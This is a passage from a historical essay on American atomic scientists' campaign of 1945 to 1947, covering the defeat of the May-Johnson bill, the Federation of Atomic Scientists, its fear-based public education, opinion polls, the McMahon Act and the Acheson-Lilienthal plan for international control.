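The order of events is consistent with protest spreading from one site to the next. Scientists in Chicago told their colleagues at Los Alamos that they objected to the bill before Los Alamos had taken a position, and Los Alamos later came to agree. But the messages also described the bill's contents, and someone who read its penalty clause with Anderson might have opposed it whatever the Chicago scientists thought. The delay at Los Alamos is better evidence that scientists influenced each other, although there the influence slowed the protest instead of spreading it, as it had in Chicago. Everyone at Los Alamos could learn what was in the bill, and many were already worried about an arms race, but they held back while a leader they admired asked them to.

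By the end of October the scientists had stopped hesitating, and those at the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week and explain "just what is at stake". Time's *The Guilty Men* reports that a few scientists were so sure nationalising atomic research would be a fatal mistake that they had talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown.

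### The Federation in Washington

From 15 October several scientists worked out of an informal headquarters at the Wardman Park Hotel in Washington. This grew into the Federation of Atomic Scientists, but its own later publications give different dates for its founding. A fiftieth-anniversary newsletter from the FAS gives 22 October 1945, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* and *Striving For A Safer World Since 1945* both give November. Other dates range from 31 October to January 1946.

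Newspapers of the time rule out the later dates. A cable from New York of 8 November, which a New Zealand newspaper printed under the headline *Atomic Power*, describes the federation as already formed, and the Manawatu Times reported the news on 10 November in *Atomic Scientists Form Federation* (1945). Drueding writes that by 31 October people from every major laboratory had gathered in Washington to found it. The federation was therefore most likely founded at the end of October or in the first days of November. The 22 October date may refer to an earlier step by the group at the hotel. The January 1946 date belongs to the wider Federation of American Scientists, which elected Higinbotham its first chairman that month.

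According to the cable, upwards of 90 per cent of the 1,300 scientific workers on the bomb, or nearly 1,200 people, had joined. A first press report probably overstates the number, but the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Message* also gives a figure of about a thousand scientists organising across the sites. In July, Szilard's petition and its variants had drawn about 150 signatures at two sites. The comparison exaggerates the change, because joining a lawful association in peacetime was a much smaller step than signing a protest to the President about a secret weapon in wartime. Members also endorsed aims that were hard to object to. They wanted to study the implications of atomic energy, make people aware of the danger, help create a secure world in which everyone could enjoy its benefits, and examine how national laws would affect international policy.

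Of the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November, only six were 35 or older. Lawrence, Oppenheimer, Conant, Compton and Fermi stayed out of the movement. Drueding thinks these absences reveal more about the movement than its list of members does, and that the senior men's public silence was one reason the younger ones stepped in. Urey and Condon were famous, but the scientists lobbying in Washington were mostly unknown. The *President's Message* describes crew cuts and bow ties on Capitol Hill, and recalls that *Newsweek* called the scientists the "reluctant lobby". It quotes a history of the Atomic Energy Commission that attributes some of this reluctance to a belief that science should stay out of politics.

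The Federation had a small office and one secretary. Higinbotham came to Washington and offered to spend a year running it. Scientists from the laboratories took turns coming to the city to take politicians to dinner. Higinbotham remembered visiting congressmen, talking to reporters, lecturing to local groups and answering the telephone like everybody else. The scientists could explain a subject that almost nobody in Congress understood, which few other lobbyists could do. They also encouraged other people to write to Congress, and letters against the bill arrived from all over the country. On 29 October, *Life* printed an article by Rabinowitch, Simpson and David Hill, all from Chicago, on the scientists' duty to warn the public.

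Leaders of national organisations asked to meet the scientists or came to their office. The League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, all backed civilian control. Helen Gahagan Douglas, a Democratic representative from California, argued that the bill affected relations with every other country and that Americans needed to know more before Congress acted. These allies mattered because farmers and trade unionists had enough votes to threaten many congressmen at an election, which about a thousand scientists scattered over a handful of sites did not.

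### Scientists outside the project

Support also came from scientists who had not worked at the Manhattan Project laboratories, though their aims varied. On 23 October, sixty people who described themselves as scientists, educators and civic leaders telegraphed a protest against the administrator's broad powers. On 5 November, fifty scientists in San Diego told their congressmen that the bill's security provisions threatened "independence of American thought and aspiration".

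The best-known letter of that month came from Pasadena. Members of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), the Huntington Library and the Mount Wilson Observatory had been meeting in weekly seminars on atomic energy since early October. The physicist Robert Millikan and the chemist Linus Pauling were among those who led the discussions. On 8 November the group published its conclusions in *An Open Letter to the President and the Congress*. They agreed with the Federation's main claims that other nations would learn to make bombs within a few years, and that an arms race might follow unless the world used that time to set up international control. They quoted Bohr and wanted the United States to lead the negotiations.

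Their view of the bill itself was closer to that of Oppenheimer, who also signed. They thought national control had to come before international control, so they wanted a commission at once and were willing to give it broad powers. They disliked secrecy but accepted some of it as necessary for peace, as they had during the war. They wanted the commission to include scientists, and they thought its members should approve of international control as a final goal. They wrote that the bill might need "substantial modification" but that this should not delay action. Drueding counts about 200 signers, including some from the University of California at Los Angeles, and describes them as supporters of the bill. They were neither simply supporters nor opponents, since the commission they wanted would have differed a good deal from the one in the bill.

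The Pasadena group also signed as "private citizens", the form Compton had recommended. This may show his influence, or simply that astronomers and librarians could not claim special knowledge of the bomb. The letter shows that a scientist could share all the movement's fears and still reject both its tactics and its view of what scientists were entitled to say. All 200 signers would count as supporters of the movement if support meant concern about an arms race, but most would not if it meant opposition to the bill.

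### Truman drops the bill

The House committee gradually made concessions. In the week of 22 October its members narrowed the commission's powers and softened the security provisions. They then sent the revised bill to the full House with a report, *Atomic energy act of 1945* (House Military Affairs Committee, 1945), to which some members attached dissenting views. The National WWII Museum says that the bill "sailed through the House", but this is hard to reconcile with the committee rewriting it under protest about two weeks after May had first closed the hearings. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan delayed the bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre.

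The changes did not satisfy the scientists, and in early November the Truman administration began to back away from the bill. John Snyder, director of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, gave the President an analysis of the bill's faults, including that it did too little for research into peaceful uses of atomic energy. He advised that a good law would rest on scientific expertise. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. By December, senators opposed the bill so strongly that they did not discuss it.

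The scientists believed they had won, and most historians of the movement agree. The timing supports them. On 3 October Truman wanted the bill passed quickly, but he abandoned it within two months, and scientists did almost all of the organised protesting in that time. Snyder's objections were also largely theirs. Circumstances also helped them, however. If the Bureau of the Budget really had not seen the bill in advance, officials had their own reasons to resent it. Truman had told Congress at the outset that he wanted international talks, so he could drop the bill without changing his stated policy. The scientists probably needed Vandenberg's delay most, because it gave them weeks that a faster Senate would not have allowed. May had planned a single day of hearings, and the scientists at Los Alamos alone took longer than that to decide on a position.

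On 27 November the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) opened its own hearings under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, with Condon as its scientific adviser. This time scientists were the main witnesses, and on 20 December McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control.

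## Taking the warning to the public, 1945 to 1947

Letters from voters had helped the scientists stop the May-Johnson bill. Many scientists thought voters could also help win international control once they understood the bomb. Einstein wrote in a 1946 article that Drueding quotes, "To the village square we must carry the facts of atomic energy." He believed that anyone who heard a few of those facts would see that the danger was real.

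### The Bulletin and the National Committee

In December 1945 the Atomic Scientists of Chicago published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck report, edited it with the physicist Hyman Goldsmith. They printed articles on atomic energy and politics for scientists and laymen, and every issue had an editorial supporting the movement's aims. By the end of the *Bulletin*'s first year, its circulation was about 16,000. The Federation had some 3,000 members at its height, according to Lawrence Wittner's *Nuclear Protest Movements*, so most copies must have gone to people outside it.

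The *Bulletin*'s clock first appeared on the cover in June 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Met Lab physicist, drew the hands at seven minutes to midnight because they looked right there. The editors first used the clock to gauge danger in 1949, when they moved the hands forward after the first Soviet atomic test.

To reach people who would not subscribe to such a magazine, the Federation and eleven civilian organisations founded the National Committee on Atomic Information in November 1945. The committee sent speakers and newsletters to church groups, labour unions and the League of Women Voters, all of which already had members, meeting rooms and mailing lists. By April 1946 its newsletter, *Atomic Information*, had a circulation of 10,000, and by June the committee had sold 30,000 copies of a leaflet, *Education for Survival*. The American Association of University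 Women made atomic information the theme of its annual dinner, and 300 young Congregationalists re-enacted the Senate's atomic energy hearings at a summer conference.

The partner groups could spread the warning through people their members already knew, which the scientists could not do alone. A church member could hear it from others at her own church, and Granovetter's model gives friends more weight than strangers. Because the committee was tax-exempt, however, it could not campaign for a particular bill. *Education for Survival* advised readers to tell their congressmen to find a way to banish war, but did not specify one.

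The scientists also hired a publicist, Michael Amrine, and placed articles by well-known physicists in magazines from *Life* to *The Rotarian*. The actress Donna Reed contacted her old science teacher, who had gone to work at Oak Ridge, and this led to *The Beginning or the End*, an MGM feature film about the making of the bomb. The Federation advised on the script, but the studio invented so much that the scientists would not endorse the film.

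### No secret, no defence, world control

*Education for Survival* opened with the three claims that the Los Alamos scientists had made in 1945: no secret, no defence, world control. The first two were meant to rule out the ways Americans might hope to stay safe alone. The United States would not need a defence if it could keep the bomb to itself, and other countries' bombs would matter much less if it could build one. With neither, its cities would be safe only if no country had atomic bombs, and only an authority with power inside every country could ensure that.

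The movement made this case at length in *One World or None*, a book of essays that Katharine Way of the Met Lab and Dexter Masters of the publisher McGraw-Hill brought out in March 1946. Writing about the secret of the bomb, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe compared the information, people and materials available to other countries. They thought any industrial country could build a bomb in about six years. Drueding says that Groves was promoting an estimate of sixty years, though Higinbotham remembered him saying fifteen. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three and a half years after the book was published.

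Louis Ridenour argued that no system of intercepting missiles could be perfect and that an imperfect one would be unacceptable against atomic bombs. Higinbotham had reached much the same conclusion on the night after the first test. Edward Condon considered bombs delivered without an aircraft, hidden in crates, pianos or filing cabinets. He recalled that Oppenheimer had suggested a screwdriver when a congressman asked whether any instrument could detect a bomb inside a crate.

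The step from these claims to world control was the weakest part of the argument. Someone could accept that there was no secret and no defence, and still conclude that the United States should keep so many bombs that nobody would dare attack it. The scientists answered that an arms race would itself bring on a war, as Franck's committee had argued in June 1945. That is a claim about how governments behave, which physicists had no special knowledge of. But a flier for the movement listed other claims of this kind among six points "accepted by all atomic scientists", including that countries would use atomic bombs in the next war and that preparing for such a war would ruin society. Drueding counts only three of the six points as technical, and Teller had made a similar objection in 1945.

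The scientists also disagreed about what world control would involve. In *One World or None*, Szilard proposed changing the Espionage Act so that scientists could legally report their own country's violations, and having the President ask them to do so. Einstein wanted an international organisation with its own armed forces. In the last chapter, the Federation avoided choosing between these proposals and asked readers to discuss the book with friends and write to Congress. Elmer Davis, who had run the government's wartime information office, found the contributors convincing on physics but complained of their "terrifying unawareness of politics". This was a fair criticism of the book's optimism, although Davis had no plan of his own.

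### Putting the bomb over Chicago

*One World or None* cost a dollar and sold nearly 100,000 copies, according to Drueding, who takes the number from Alice Kimball Smith. She also writes of copies "sold and distributed", so the total may include copies the movement gave away. The total comes to about one copy for every 1,400 Americans.

One contributor, Philip Morrison, had worked on the bomb and was among the first Americans to see the ruins of Hiroshima. He gave Japan only a few pages of his essay and used the rest to describe an imaginary attack on New York. He explained that Americans did not know Hiroshima's streets, so even photographs of the damage stayed "abstract and remote".

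*One World or None*, a short film that the National Committee sponsored and released in the autumn of 1946, was also meant to make the danger concrete. One sequence compares weapons by how many people each can kill. A Roman soldier's lance kills one, a cannon of Napoleon's perhaps a dozen, the German gun Big Bertha up to 88, a V-2 rocket 168 on average, and the Hiroshima bomb more than 100,000. The last step multiplies the toll by about 600, and no earlier step multiplies it by more than about twelve. Another sequence shows the dead as rings of crosses on a map of Chicago, where local viewers could look for their own streets.

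Radio writers used the method too. Early in 1946 a Chicago station broadcast a programme about an atomic attack on the city. Boyer (1998) quotes it in *Fallout*: "Chicago was simply closed, and the troops did not allow anyone to return."

Boyer, a historian of American culture, thinks this approach was morally damaging. The campaigners used Hiroshima and Nagasaki as warnings about American cities, which made it easier not to think about what had happened to the Japanese ones. One supporter of international control asked the pacifist A. J. Muste to tone down his criticism of the bombing because it distracted from the political work. The request made some tactical sense, since most Americans approved of the bombing, but it meant that the movement avoided the question that had mattered most to Szilard in July 1945, which was whether it was morally right to use the bomb on Japan.

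### Einstein raises the money

In the spring of 1946 Daniel Melcher, the National Committee's director, decided that the public would pay for a bigger campaign. Harold Oram, a New York fundraiser, estimated that it could bring in $20,000 a month if a prominent scientist led it. The two men went to Princeton to see Einstein, and their meeting led to the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein chaired. Its early members included Urey, Szilard, Bethe and Condon. Einstein had not worked on the Manhattan Project, but he was far better known than Higinbotham.

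The committee sent its first telegrams to possible donors in late May 1946. "The unleashed power of the atom has changed everything save our modes of thinking", Einstein wrote, and he asked for money to tell people that a new type of thinking was essential. He requested $200,000, according to a newspaper headline of 25 May; Drueding's figure of two thousand dollars must be a slip. The appeal raised nearly $100,000.

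The Federation could not receive any of this money. To keep its tax exemption, the Emergency Committee had to fund education rather than lobbying, so most of the money went to the *Bulletin* and the National Committee. The Federation had spent a little over $23,000 between January and August 1946, about a quarter of what Einstein's first appeal raised, and by September it was $10,000 in debt. In December it set up a separate educational body that could accept donations, and the Emergency Committee gave that body $13,600. The tax rules thus favoured general warnings over campaigns for particular laws. The vagueness of the movement's public message probably came partly from its scientists' faith in facts and partly from its sources of money.

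### Why the scientists used fear

Many of the scientists were frightened. Urey began a January 1946 article in *Collier's* with "I write this to frighten you", and went on to say that he and every scientist he knew were frightened for their lives. If he believed that, a calm article would have misled readers.

The scientists also thought only fear worked. One Manhattan Project veteran told the *New Yorker* in November 1945 that only "the preaching of doom" was dependable and that people yawned at everything else. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker to "scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background". Boyer describes a deliberate plan to use mass fear to produce a mass demand to abolish the weapon. The speeches and broadcasts usually ended by telling the audience to support international control, which gave frightened people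 something to do.

Others at the time also doubted the scientists' approach. Niels Bohr wanted them to say more about what countries could gain by cooperating. The critic Lewis Mumford observed in 1946 that the louder the scientists shouted, the less anyone heard them. In 1947 David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained that Americans had heard almost nothing but horror stories for two years, and warned that people too scared to think would not produce good policy. Lilienthal was promoting peaceful uses of atomic energy, so he had his own reasons to want the subject changed.

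Rabinowitch came to agree with the critics. In the *Bulletin* of January 1951 he wrote that the scientists had left Americans "half-educated", because people had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation was the way out. He thought the scientists had tried to frighten men into being rational and had instead frightened many into "abject fear or blind hatred".

### What Americans told the pollsters

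Most Americans approved of both the development and the use of the bomb. In a poll of 10 to 15 August 1945, reported in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Want a Nuclear-Free World* (2020), 85 per cent approved of using it on Japanese cities. In a Gallup poll published in September, 69 per cent called its development a good thing and 17 per cent called it a bad thing.

In November a *Fortune* magazine poll offered more choices. Only 4.5 per cent said that the United States should not have used the bomb at all, and 13.8 per cent would have dropped the first one on an unpopulated region. Another 53.5 per cent would have bombed the two cities "just as we did", and 22.7 per cent wished the country had quickly used many more bombs before Japan could surrender. At the Met Lab in July, by contrast, 85 per cent had wanted some step short of full military use first. The Met Lab staff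 voted during the war and on different options, but the gap is probably too large for the difference in wording to explain fully.

Despite public approval of the past bombing, nearly 70 per cent of people said in October 1945 that nobody should use atomic weapons again, according to the National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?*

The table gives polls by *Fortune*, the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) and George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion (AIPO) on the movement's three claims.

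| Date | Pollster | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1945 | AIPO | Can the United States keep the secret to itself, or will other nations develop atomic bombs? | Can keep it 22%; others will develop bombs 65%; no opinion 13% |
| 27 October 1945 | AIPO | Should the secret go under the control of the UN Security Council, or should the United States keep it? | UN control 17%; keep it 71%; no opinion 12% |
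| 24 November 1945 | NORC | For defence, should the country rely more on making better atomic bombs than anyone else, or on the world organization's ability to prevent any country from using them? | Own bombs 43%; world organization 48%; undecided 9% |
| 30 November 1945 | *Fortune* | How long before some other country develops a bomb without American help? | Under five years 52.7%; about five 12.9%; more than five 11.7%; never 4.5%; don't know 18.2% |
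| 1 December 1945 | NORC | Which would work better: a world police force with atomic bombs, or a kind of world government that forbids every country to make them? | Police force 31%; world government 54%; undecided 15% |
| 8 December 1945 | NORC | How much danger is there of someone using the bomb against the United States in the next 25 years? | Very real 59%; slight 24%; none 10%; undecided 7% |

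By the end of October 1945, about two-thirds of Americans already accepted that the secret of the atomic bomb would not last. The scientists were only partly responsible, since they had hardly begun to speak in public and Truman had told Congress the same thing on 3 October.

Poll answers on international control depended heavily on the question. When pollsters asked about giving up "the secret", 71 per cent wanted to keep it. When they asked about stopping every country from using the bomb, nearly half preferred to rely on the world organization. The 54 per cent support for a kind of world government seems even more favourable to the movement, but pollsters had told people to suppose that the world organization would try to control the bomb and asked only how, so nobody could answer that it should not try.

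### Attention without much worry

A more detailed survey followed in June and August 1946, before and after the navy's atomic tests at Bikini in the Pacific. Interviewers let people explain their answers, and Eberhart (1947) reported the results in the *Bulletin*. Ninety-eight per cent had heard of the bomb, including some people who had never heard of the United Nations, and almost everyone described it as enormously destructive.

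The scientists' own publications can explain little of this. Most people had learned about the bomb from newspapers and the radio, and fewer than one in a hundred had got most of their information from books. Only a third remembered seeing it in a film or newsreel. Scientists did write for newspapers and speak on the radio, but so did many others, and newspapers would have put the destruction of two cities on their front pages without the Federation's help.

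Only a quarter of the people in the survey agreed with the second claim, that there could be no defence. Well over a third thought the United States would find a defence before any other country had the bomb, and this belief was common even among the relatively well informed. People who held it reasoned that scientists clever enough to invent the bomb could also invent a defence against it, so admiration for the scientists made it easier to disbelieve what they said about the limits of science.

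The Bikini tests affected public opinion less than the scientists feared. The first bomb sank few of the target ships, and Drueding writes that this left the public with a lasting impression of a weaker weapon. But Eberhart found that the tests had surprised many people without changing their belief that the bomb was unlike any other weapon. Only about one per cent said that anyone had exaggerated its danger.

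Half of the people said they were not worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted that they were. Few of the unworried thought they were safe. They accepted the scientists' description of the weapon but reached the opposite conclusion about what to do, saying that there was no use worrying about something they could not help, or that it was a job for the government. "The building business is too complicated now for me to worry about the bomb", one man said. Some even took comfort from the bomb's power, because they thought no government would dare start a war when retaliation was certain.

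The campaign had also failed to win the public over on international control. People in the survey overwhelmingly opposed giving the United Nations control of the bomb. Most of them took this to mean handing the secret to foreigners, though many had just said that other countries would soon have the bomb anyway. A third could not say even vaguely what the United Nations was for, so an argument about its powers could hardly have reached them.

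### Did fear prepare Americans for the arms race?

Boyer argues that the scientists not only failed but helped cause what they most wanted to prevent. They terrified people and offered international control as the remedy. When the negotiations failed, the terror remained, and Americans looked for safety in having more and bigger bombs than anyone else. The arms race and the anti-Soviet mood, Boyer writes, were "rooted in the very terror that they had themselves so assiduously cultivated". He cites the public's strong support for the hydrogen bomb in 1950 as evidence.

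One pair of polls fits his argument well. Time reported that the share of Americans who thought developing the bomb was a good idea had fallen from 69 per cent in September 1945 to 55 per cent. Yet the share who wanted the country to keep making bombs had risen from 61 per cent in May 1946 to 70 per cent. One would expect this pattern if fear were driving Americans to arm.

The timing of other polls fits less well. In September 1945, when the laboratory groups were still keeping publicly quiet, 73 per cent of respondents already wanted the United States to keep the secret to itself, and 71 per cent did in October. The scientists did not create that preference, although they may have failed to weaken it. Boyer's mechanism also needs a terrified public, but Eberhart found that most people were not even worried. They may have understated their fear to an interviewer, and she expected a threatening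 incident to change their mood quickly. The Soviet test of 1949 was such an incident. The campaign could therefore have left a fear that surfaced only later, but no poll from 1945 to 1947 can confirm that.

Distrust of the Soviet Union explains the same changes more simply. Old Magazine Articles quotes William Lydgate, the editor of the Gallup Poll, who wrote that within a year of Japan's defeat "almost nobody thought Russia would co-operate with us". Eberhart found that people who wanted to keep the secret often mentioned Russia. Someone who expected a hostile country to get the bomb soon had a reason to want more American bombs, whether or not he had read Urey in *Collier's*. The scientists' warning that the monopoly would be short may have contributed more to the build-up than their descriptions of burning cities.

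Wittner judges the campaign's legacy more favourably. He thinks that by publicising the horror of nuclear war, the scientists and their allies helped to stigmatise the bomb and made it harder for governments to use it again. The Korean War offers mixed evidence for this. Truman never used the bomb there, but 28 per cent of Americans favoured doing so in August 1950, and by late 1951 slightly more than half favoured using it on military targets.

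## Civilian control won, international control lost, 1946 to 1947

McMahon's bill of 20 December 1945 met nearly every objection the scientists had raised against the May-Johnson bill. A young assistant to the Senate committee's counsel drafted it, and Drueding sees the influence of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago and other groups in the text. The scientists had been teaching the committee "physics for senators", believing that senators who understood the atom could write sensible laws about it. People in government still often told them they weren't competent to discuss policy, because they were scientists and not senators.

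The first version of the bill put atomic energy under a full-time civilian commission that answered to the President. Only the commission could produce and distribute fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. It would control the release of new scientific information but would also have a duty to spread it, and it could not issue new security regulations. Penalties would not exceed those in the Espionage Act, and any later international agreement would override the bill. The scientists wanted a few changes but fully supported the bill.

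Hearings on the bill began on 22 January 1946. The only serious opposition came from James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, who complained that the bill set up no formal channel between the commission and the armed forces. Harrison Davies, a biochemist who replied for the Federation, agreed that the commission had to talk to the military, but he thought any military control would break with the American tradition of civilian government. On 31 January Truman wrote to McMahon in support of a civilian commission, and newspapers across the country put the letter on their front pages. Two weeks later even Robert Patterson, whose War Department had written the May-Johnson bill, testified for civilian control, without much enthusiasm.

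### The spy news and the Vandenberg amendment

On 16 February, two days after Patterson testified, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Canadian authorities had arrested 22 people on suspicion of passing information to the Soviet Union, some of it about the bomb. In a closed session, Groves told McMahon's committee that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had given Soviet agents information about the Manhattan Project.

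Letters to Congress supporting the bill fell to a trickle almost overnight. Groves claimed that more about the bomb had leaked in four weeks through Senate hearings and "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" than in the whole war. The one spy he had named to the senators was a project physicist whose secret dealings with Soviet agents had nothing to do with public hearings, but the charge was hard to answer while the arrests were in the news. The movement also learned on 22 February that Niels Bohr had failed to get a visa.

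On 12 March Arthur Vandenberg, who had held up the May-Johnson bill in the autumn, proposed a military liaison board. His amendment would have required the commission to consult the board on everything the board considered related to defence, and would have let the board look into all of the commission's business. Officers could have decided how far their own authority went. The scientists objected that this was military control again, and that more secrecy would slow research and so make the country less safe.

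The movement had allies outside science. Supporters of civilian control had formed an Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy, according to the National WWII Museum, and in the spring the Federation joined forces with a coalition of lay organisations. But the amendment changed mainly because Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington on 19 March and managed to meet General Eisenhower, the army's Chief of Staff. Eisenhower was enthusiastic about limiting the military's power over atomic energy. With his support, Hogness and Vandenberg reworded the amendment so that the liaison committee dealt only with military applications and answered to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. Some groups thought Hogness could have got more if he had asked, and none of them endorsed the new wording, but they did not actively oppose it. The Senate committee accepted it on 2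 April.

The scientists lost more ground on secrecy that month. The committee changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and made atomic information secret unless the commission released it, instead of open unless the commission restricted it. The committee also doubled the penalties, to $20,000 and ten years in prison. (Drueding attributes these changes to a House committee, but the bill was still in the Senate.) The scientists had been telling the public since the previous autumn that there was no secret to keep. The Federation's leaders nevertheless decided to ignore their objections and treat the bill as a compromise. The Senate passed it on 1 June by voice vote, after two hours.

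### The House and the final text

On 10 June the bill went to Andrew May's House Military Affairs Committee. After two days of encouraging public hearings, the committee met in private. Rumours soon spread of amendments that would put two military men on the commission and let the President authorise the armed forces to make their own atomic weapons.

In July Representative J. Parnell Thomas tried to stop the bill with a report on Oak Ridge by Ernie Adamson, chief counsel of the House Un-American Activities Committee. Some of the charges were true, but Thomas made them sound sinister. The Oak Ridge scientists did want some form of world government, oppose army supervision, and intend to keep communicating with people abroad. Other charges were false, including a claim that the site's security officers thought the peace and security of the country were "definitely in danger". Adolph Sabath,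 an Illinois Democrat, refuted the report, but Thomas read all of it into the record.

The House passed the bill on 20 July by 265 votes to 79, with 71 amendments. As soon as the scientists knew which negotiators would reconcile the House and Senate versions, they began telegraphing, telephoning and visiting them. The negotiators removed the military members from the commission and dropped the House's section on patents. Both houses approved the result on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

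The table compares the final text, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946), with the two bills that preceded it.

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | McMahon Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | Part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy | Full-time civilian commission | Five full-time commissioners |
| Military's part | Officers could be administrator and deputy | No formal liaison | Liaison committee; an officer heads one division |
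| Information | Commission could declare any information secret at its source | Open unless the commission restricts it | Secret unless the commission releases it |
| Heaviest penalty | 30 years and $300,000 | No more than under the Espionage Act | Death |

The scientists plainly won on who would govern atomic energy. The commissioners could hold no other job, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, which protected them better than the May-Johnson bill would have. Congress exempted only one position, the director of the Division of Military Application, from the old laws against military officers holding civil posts. That director had to come from the armed forces. But Congress kept some control over the arrangement, since the first commissioners' terms would all expire after two years.

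The military's part was smaller than under the May-Johnson bill, but it was more than advisory. If the liaison committee thought a decision harmed the armed forces, it could appeal to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, either of whom could take the matter to the President. One of the rumoured House amendments also survived in the final Act, which let the President authorise the armed forces to "manufacture, produce, or acquire" atomic weapons (quoted in The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). In practice, the commission kept almost the entire stockpile under Truman, but the military held nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onward, so the victory on custody of the bombs lasted less than ten years.

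University physicists also did better under the McMahon Act than they would have under May-Johnson. The Act required the commission to support independent research and to distribute enough fissionable material for it, but never enough for any one applicant to build a bomb. Research contracts could not restrict publication more than the law already did.

The Act created a category called restricted data, which covered information about making atomic weapons. This information was secret from the moment anyone produced it until the commission declassified it. The rule applied to allies too, so it cut off the British and Canadians, who had helped build the bomb. According to Drueding, the final version also gave the FBI wide powers and allowed the death penalty for intentional leaks. The scientists had protested against the prison terms in the May-Johnson bill, but they thanked McMahon and Vandenberg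 for this law.

### Who won civilian control?

A legal scholar quoted by the National WWII Museum wrote in 1948 that the scientists had been "a major political factor" in the legislation. He was impressed that young political unknowns had prevailed over tired legislators. The scientists certainly did much to stop the first bill, and they helped shape the second, partly through Edward Condon, the Senate committee's scientific adviser.

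Events after the spy news suggest that the scientists needed allies to get what they wanted. Support in letters from the public nearly vanished in February, but the civilian commission survived. By then Truman had publicly committed himself to it, Patterson had stopped opposing it, and Eisenhower was willing to help limit the army's role. On secrecy the scientists had no comparable ally, and they lost almost everything they had gained in the first text. Senators could also agree to tougher secrecy without contradicting the President's letter, which made it an easy concession to worried colleagues.

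Divisions within the government also helped. The War Department's original bill had troubled the State Department, which was still trying to negotiate an international agreement. The army's Chief of Staff wanted less military power over atomic energy than the Secretary of the Navy did, and far less than Groves, who resented the small role that McMahon left to the armed forces. McMahon framed the dispute as civilian against military control. This was a simplification, since the May-Johnson bill had also allowed for civilian officials, but voters could follow it more easily than an argument about part-time commissioners.

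Truman and Patterson had backed the May-Johnson bill in October. It is hard to see why they would have changed their positions within four months if the scientists had kept quiet. The scientists probably caused the fight over civilian control, and Truman's support determined the outcome.

The Federation then recommended David Lilienthal as the commission's first chairman and supported him through a difficult Senate confirmation. Lilienthal was head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Truman's first five commissioners included one Manhattan Project physicist, Robert Bacher. The commission took over from the army on 1 January 1947.

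### An authority to own the dangerous work

Most of the scientists cared more about international control. In November 1945 some of them in Washington began studying in detail whether inspectors could detect secret bomb-making. The War Department took over this work in January 1946 and gave it to a committee under Manson Benedict, an Oak Ridge specialist in separating uranium. Its members included Bacher and Philip Morrison.

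Others were drafting plans at the same time. In February a Columbia group that included George Pegram, who had let the university's fission papers go to print in 1939, proposed that the United States stop making bombs and fissionable material while it negotiated. Quincy Wright, a University of Chicago expert on international law, worked with the Atomic Scientists of Chicago on a draft convention that included a five-year moratorium on large-scale production and relied on an international court for enforcement.

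The State Department's plan soon overshadowed these. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, appointed five consultants on 23 January, with Lilienthal as chairman. J. Robert Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them. The others were Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne of General Electric. Oppenheimer began by teaching them nuclear physics for two days, then persuaded them to recommend a single plan, his own, which he had first outlined to the Los Alamos association.

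*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard et al., 1946) concluded that the most obvious proposal, a promise by countries not to make bombs, checked by international inspectors, could not work by itself. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to watch people as well as materials. Good scientists would not want a career of policing and auditing. The inspectors would also fall behind new developments, because nobody can look intelligently for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of. And so many foreigners asking questions in a country's industry would cause constant friction.

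The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the dangerous activities, from uranium mines to the plants that made fissionable material. Countries and private firms could do the safe ones, such as most research. This would make detection much simpler. Any national separation plant would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to work out whether it was secretly supplying a bomb programme. The Authority would also do its own research, so that it knew at least as much as anyone trying to cheat and could attract capable scientists.

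The report's weakest technical point was "denaturing", which meant adding contaminants to fissionable material so that it could fuel a power station but not a bomb. Many scientists doubted that this was hard to reverse. Groves appointed a committee that included Oppenheimer to check. They found that reversing it would take special plants and years of work, but warned against relying on denaturing for even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

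The plan let the United States keep its bombs at first. The Americans would disclose what they knew in stages, starting with what other governments needed to judge the proposal and ending with how to build the bomb. Acheson's committee thought the first disclosures might save a country with an intensive programme as much as a year, but it seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could mount one. On 17 March the committee sent the report to the Secretary of State with a letter, signed by Groves and other members, that called the report "a definitely hopeful approach".

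The State Department published the report on 28 March; Drueding wrongly gives the date as May. William Higinbotham later said that the scientists felt hopeful for the first time since the war: "We clasped the new bible in our hands and went out to ring doorbells."

### Baruch, Gromyko and the veto

The day before the report reached the State Department, Truman and Byrnes chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Oppenheimer told Higinbotham, "We're lost", and Higinbotham wrote in his journal that the news had made him "quite sick". Baruch had opposed publishing the report, which the scientists wanted to spread as widely as possible. After meeting Baruch and his advisers, Lilienthal noted that they had talked about preparing Americans for a Russian refusal.

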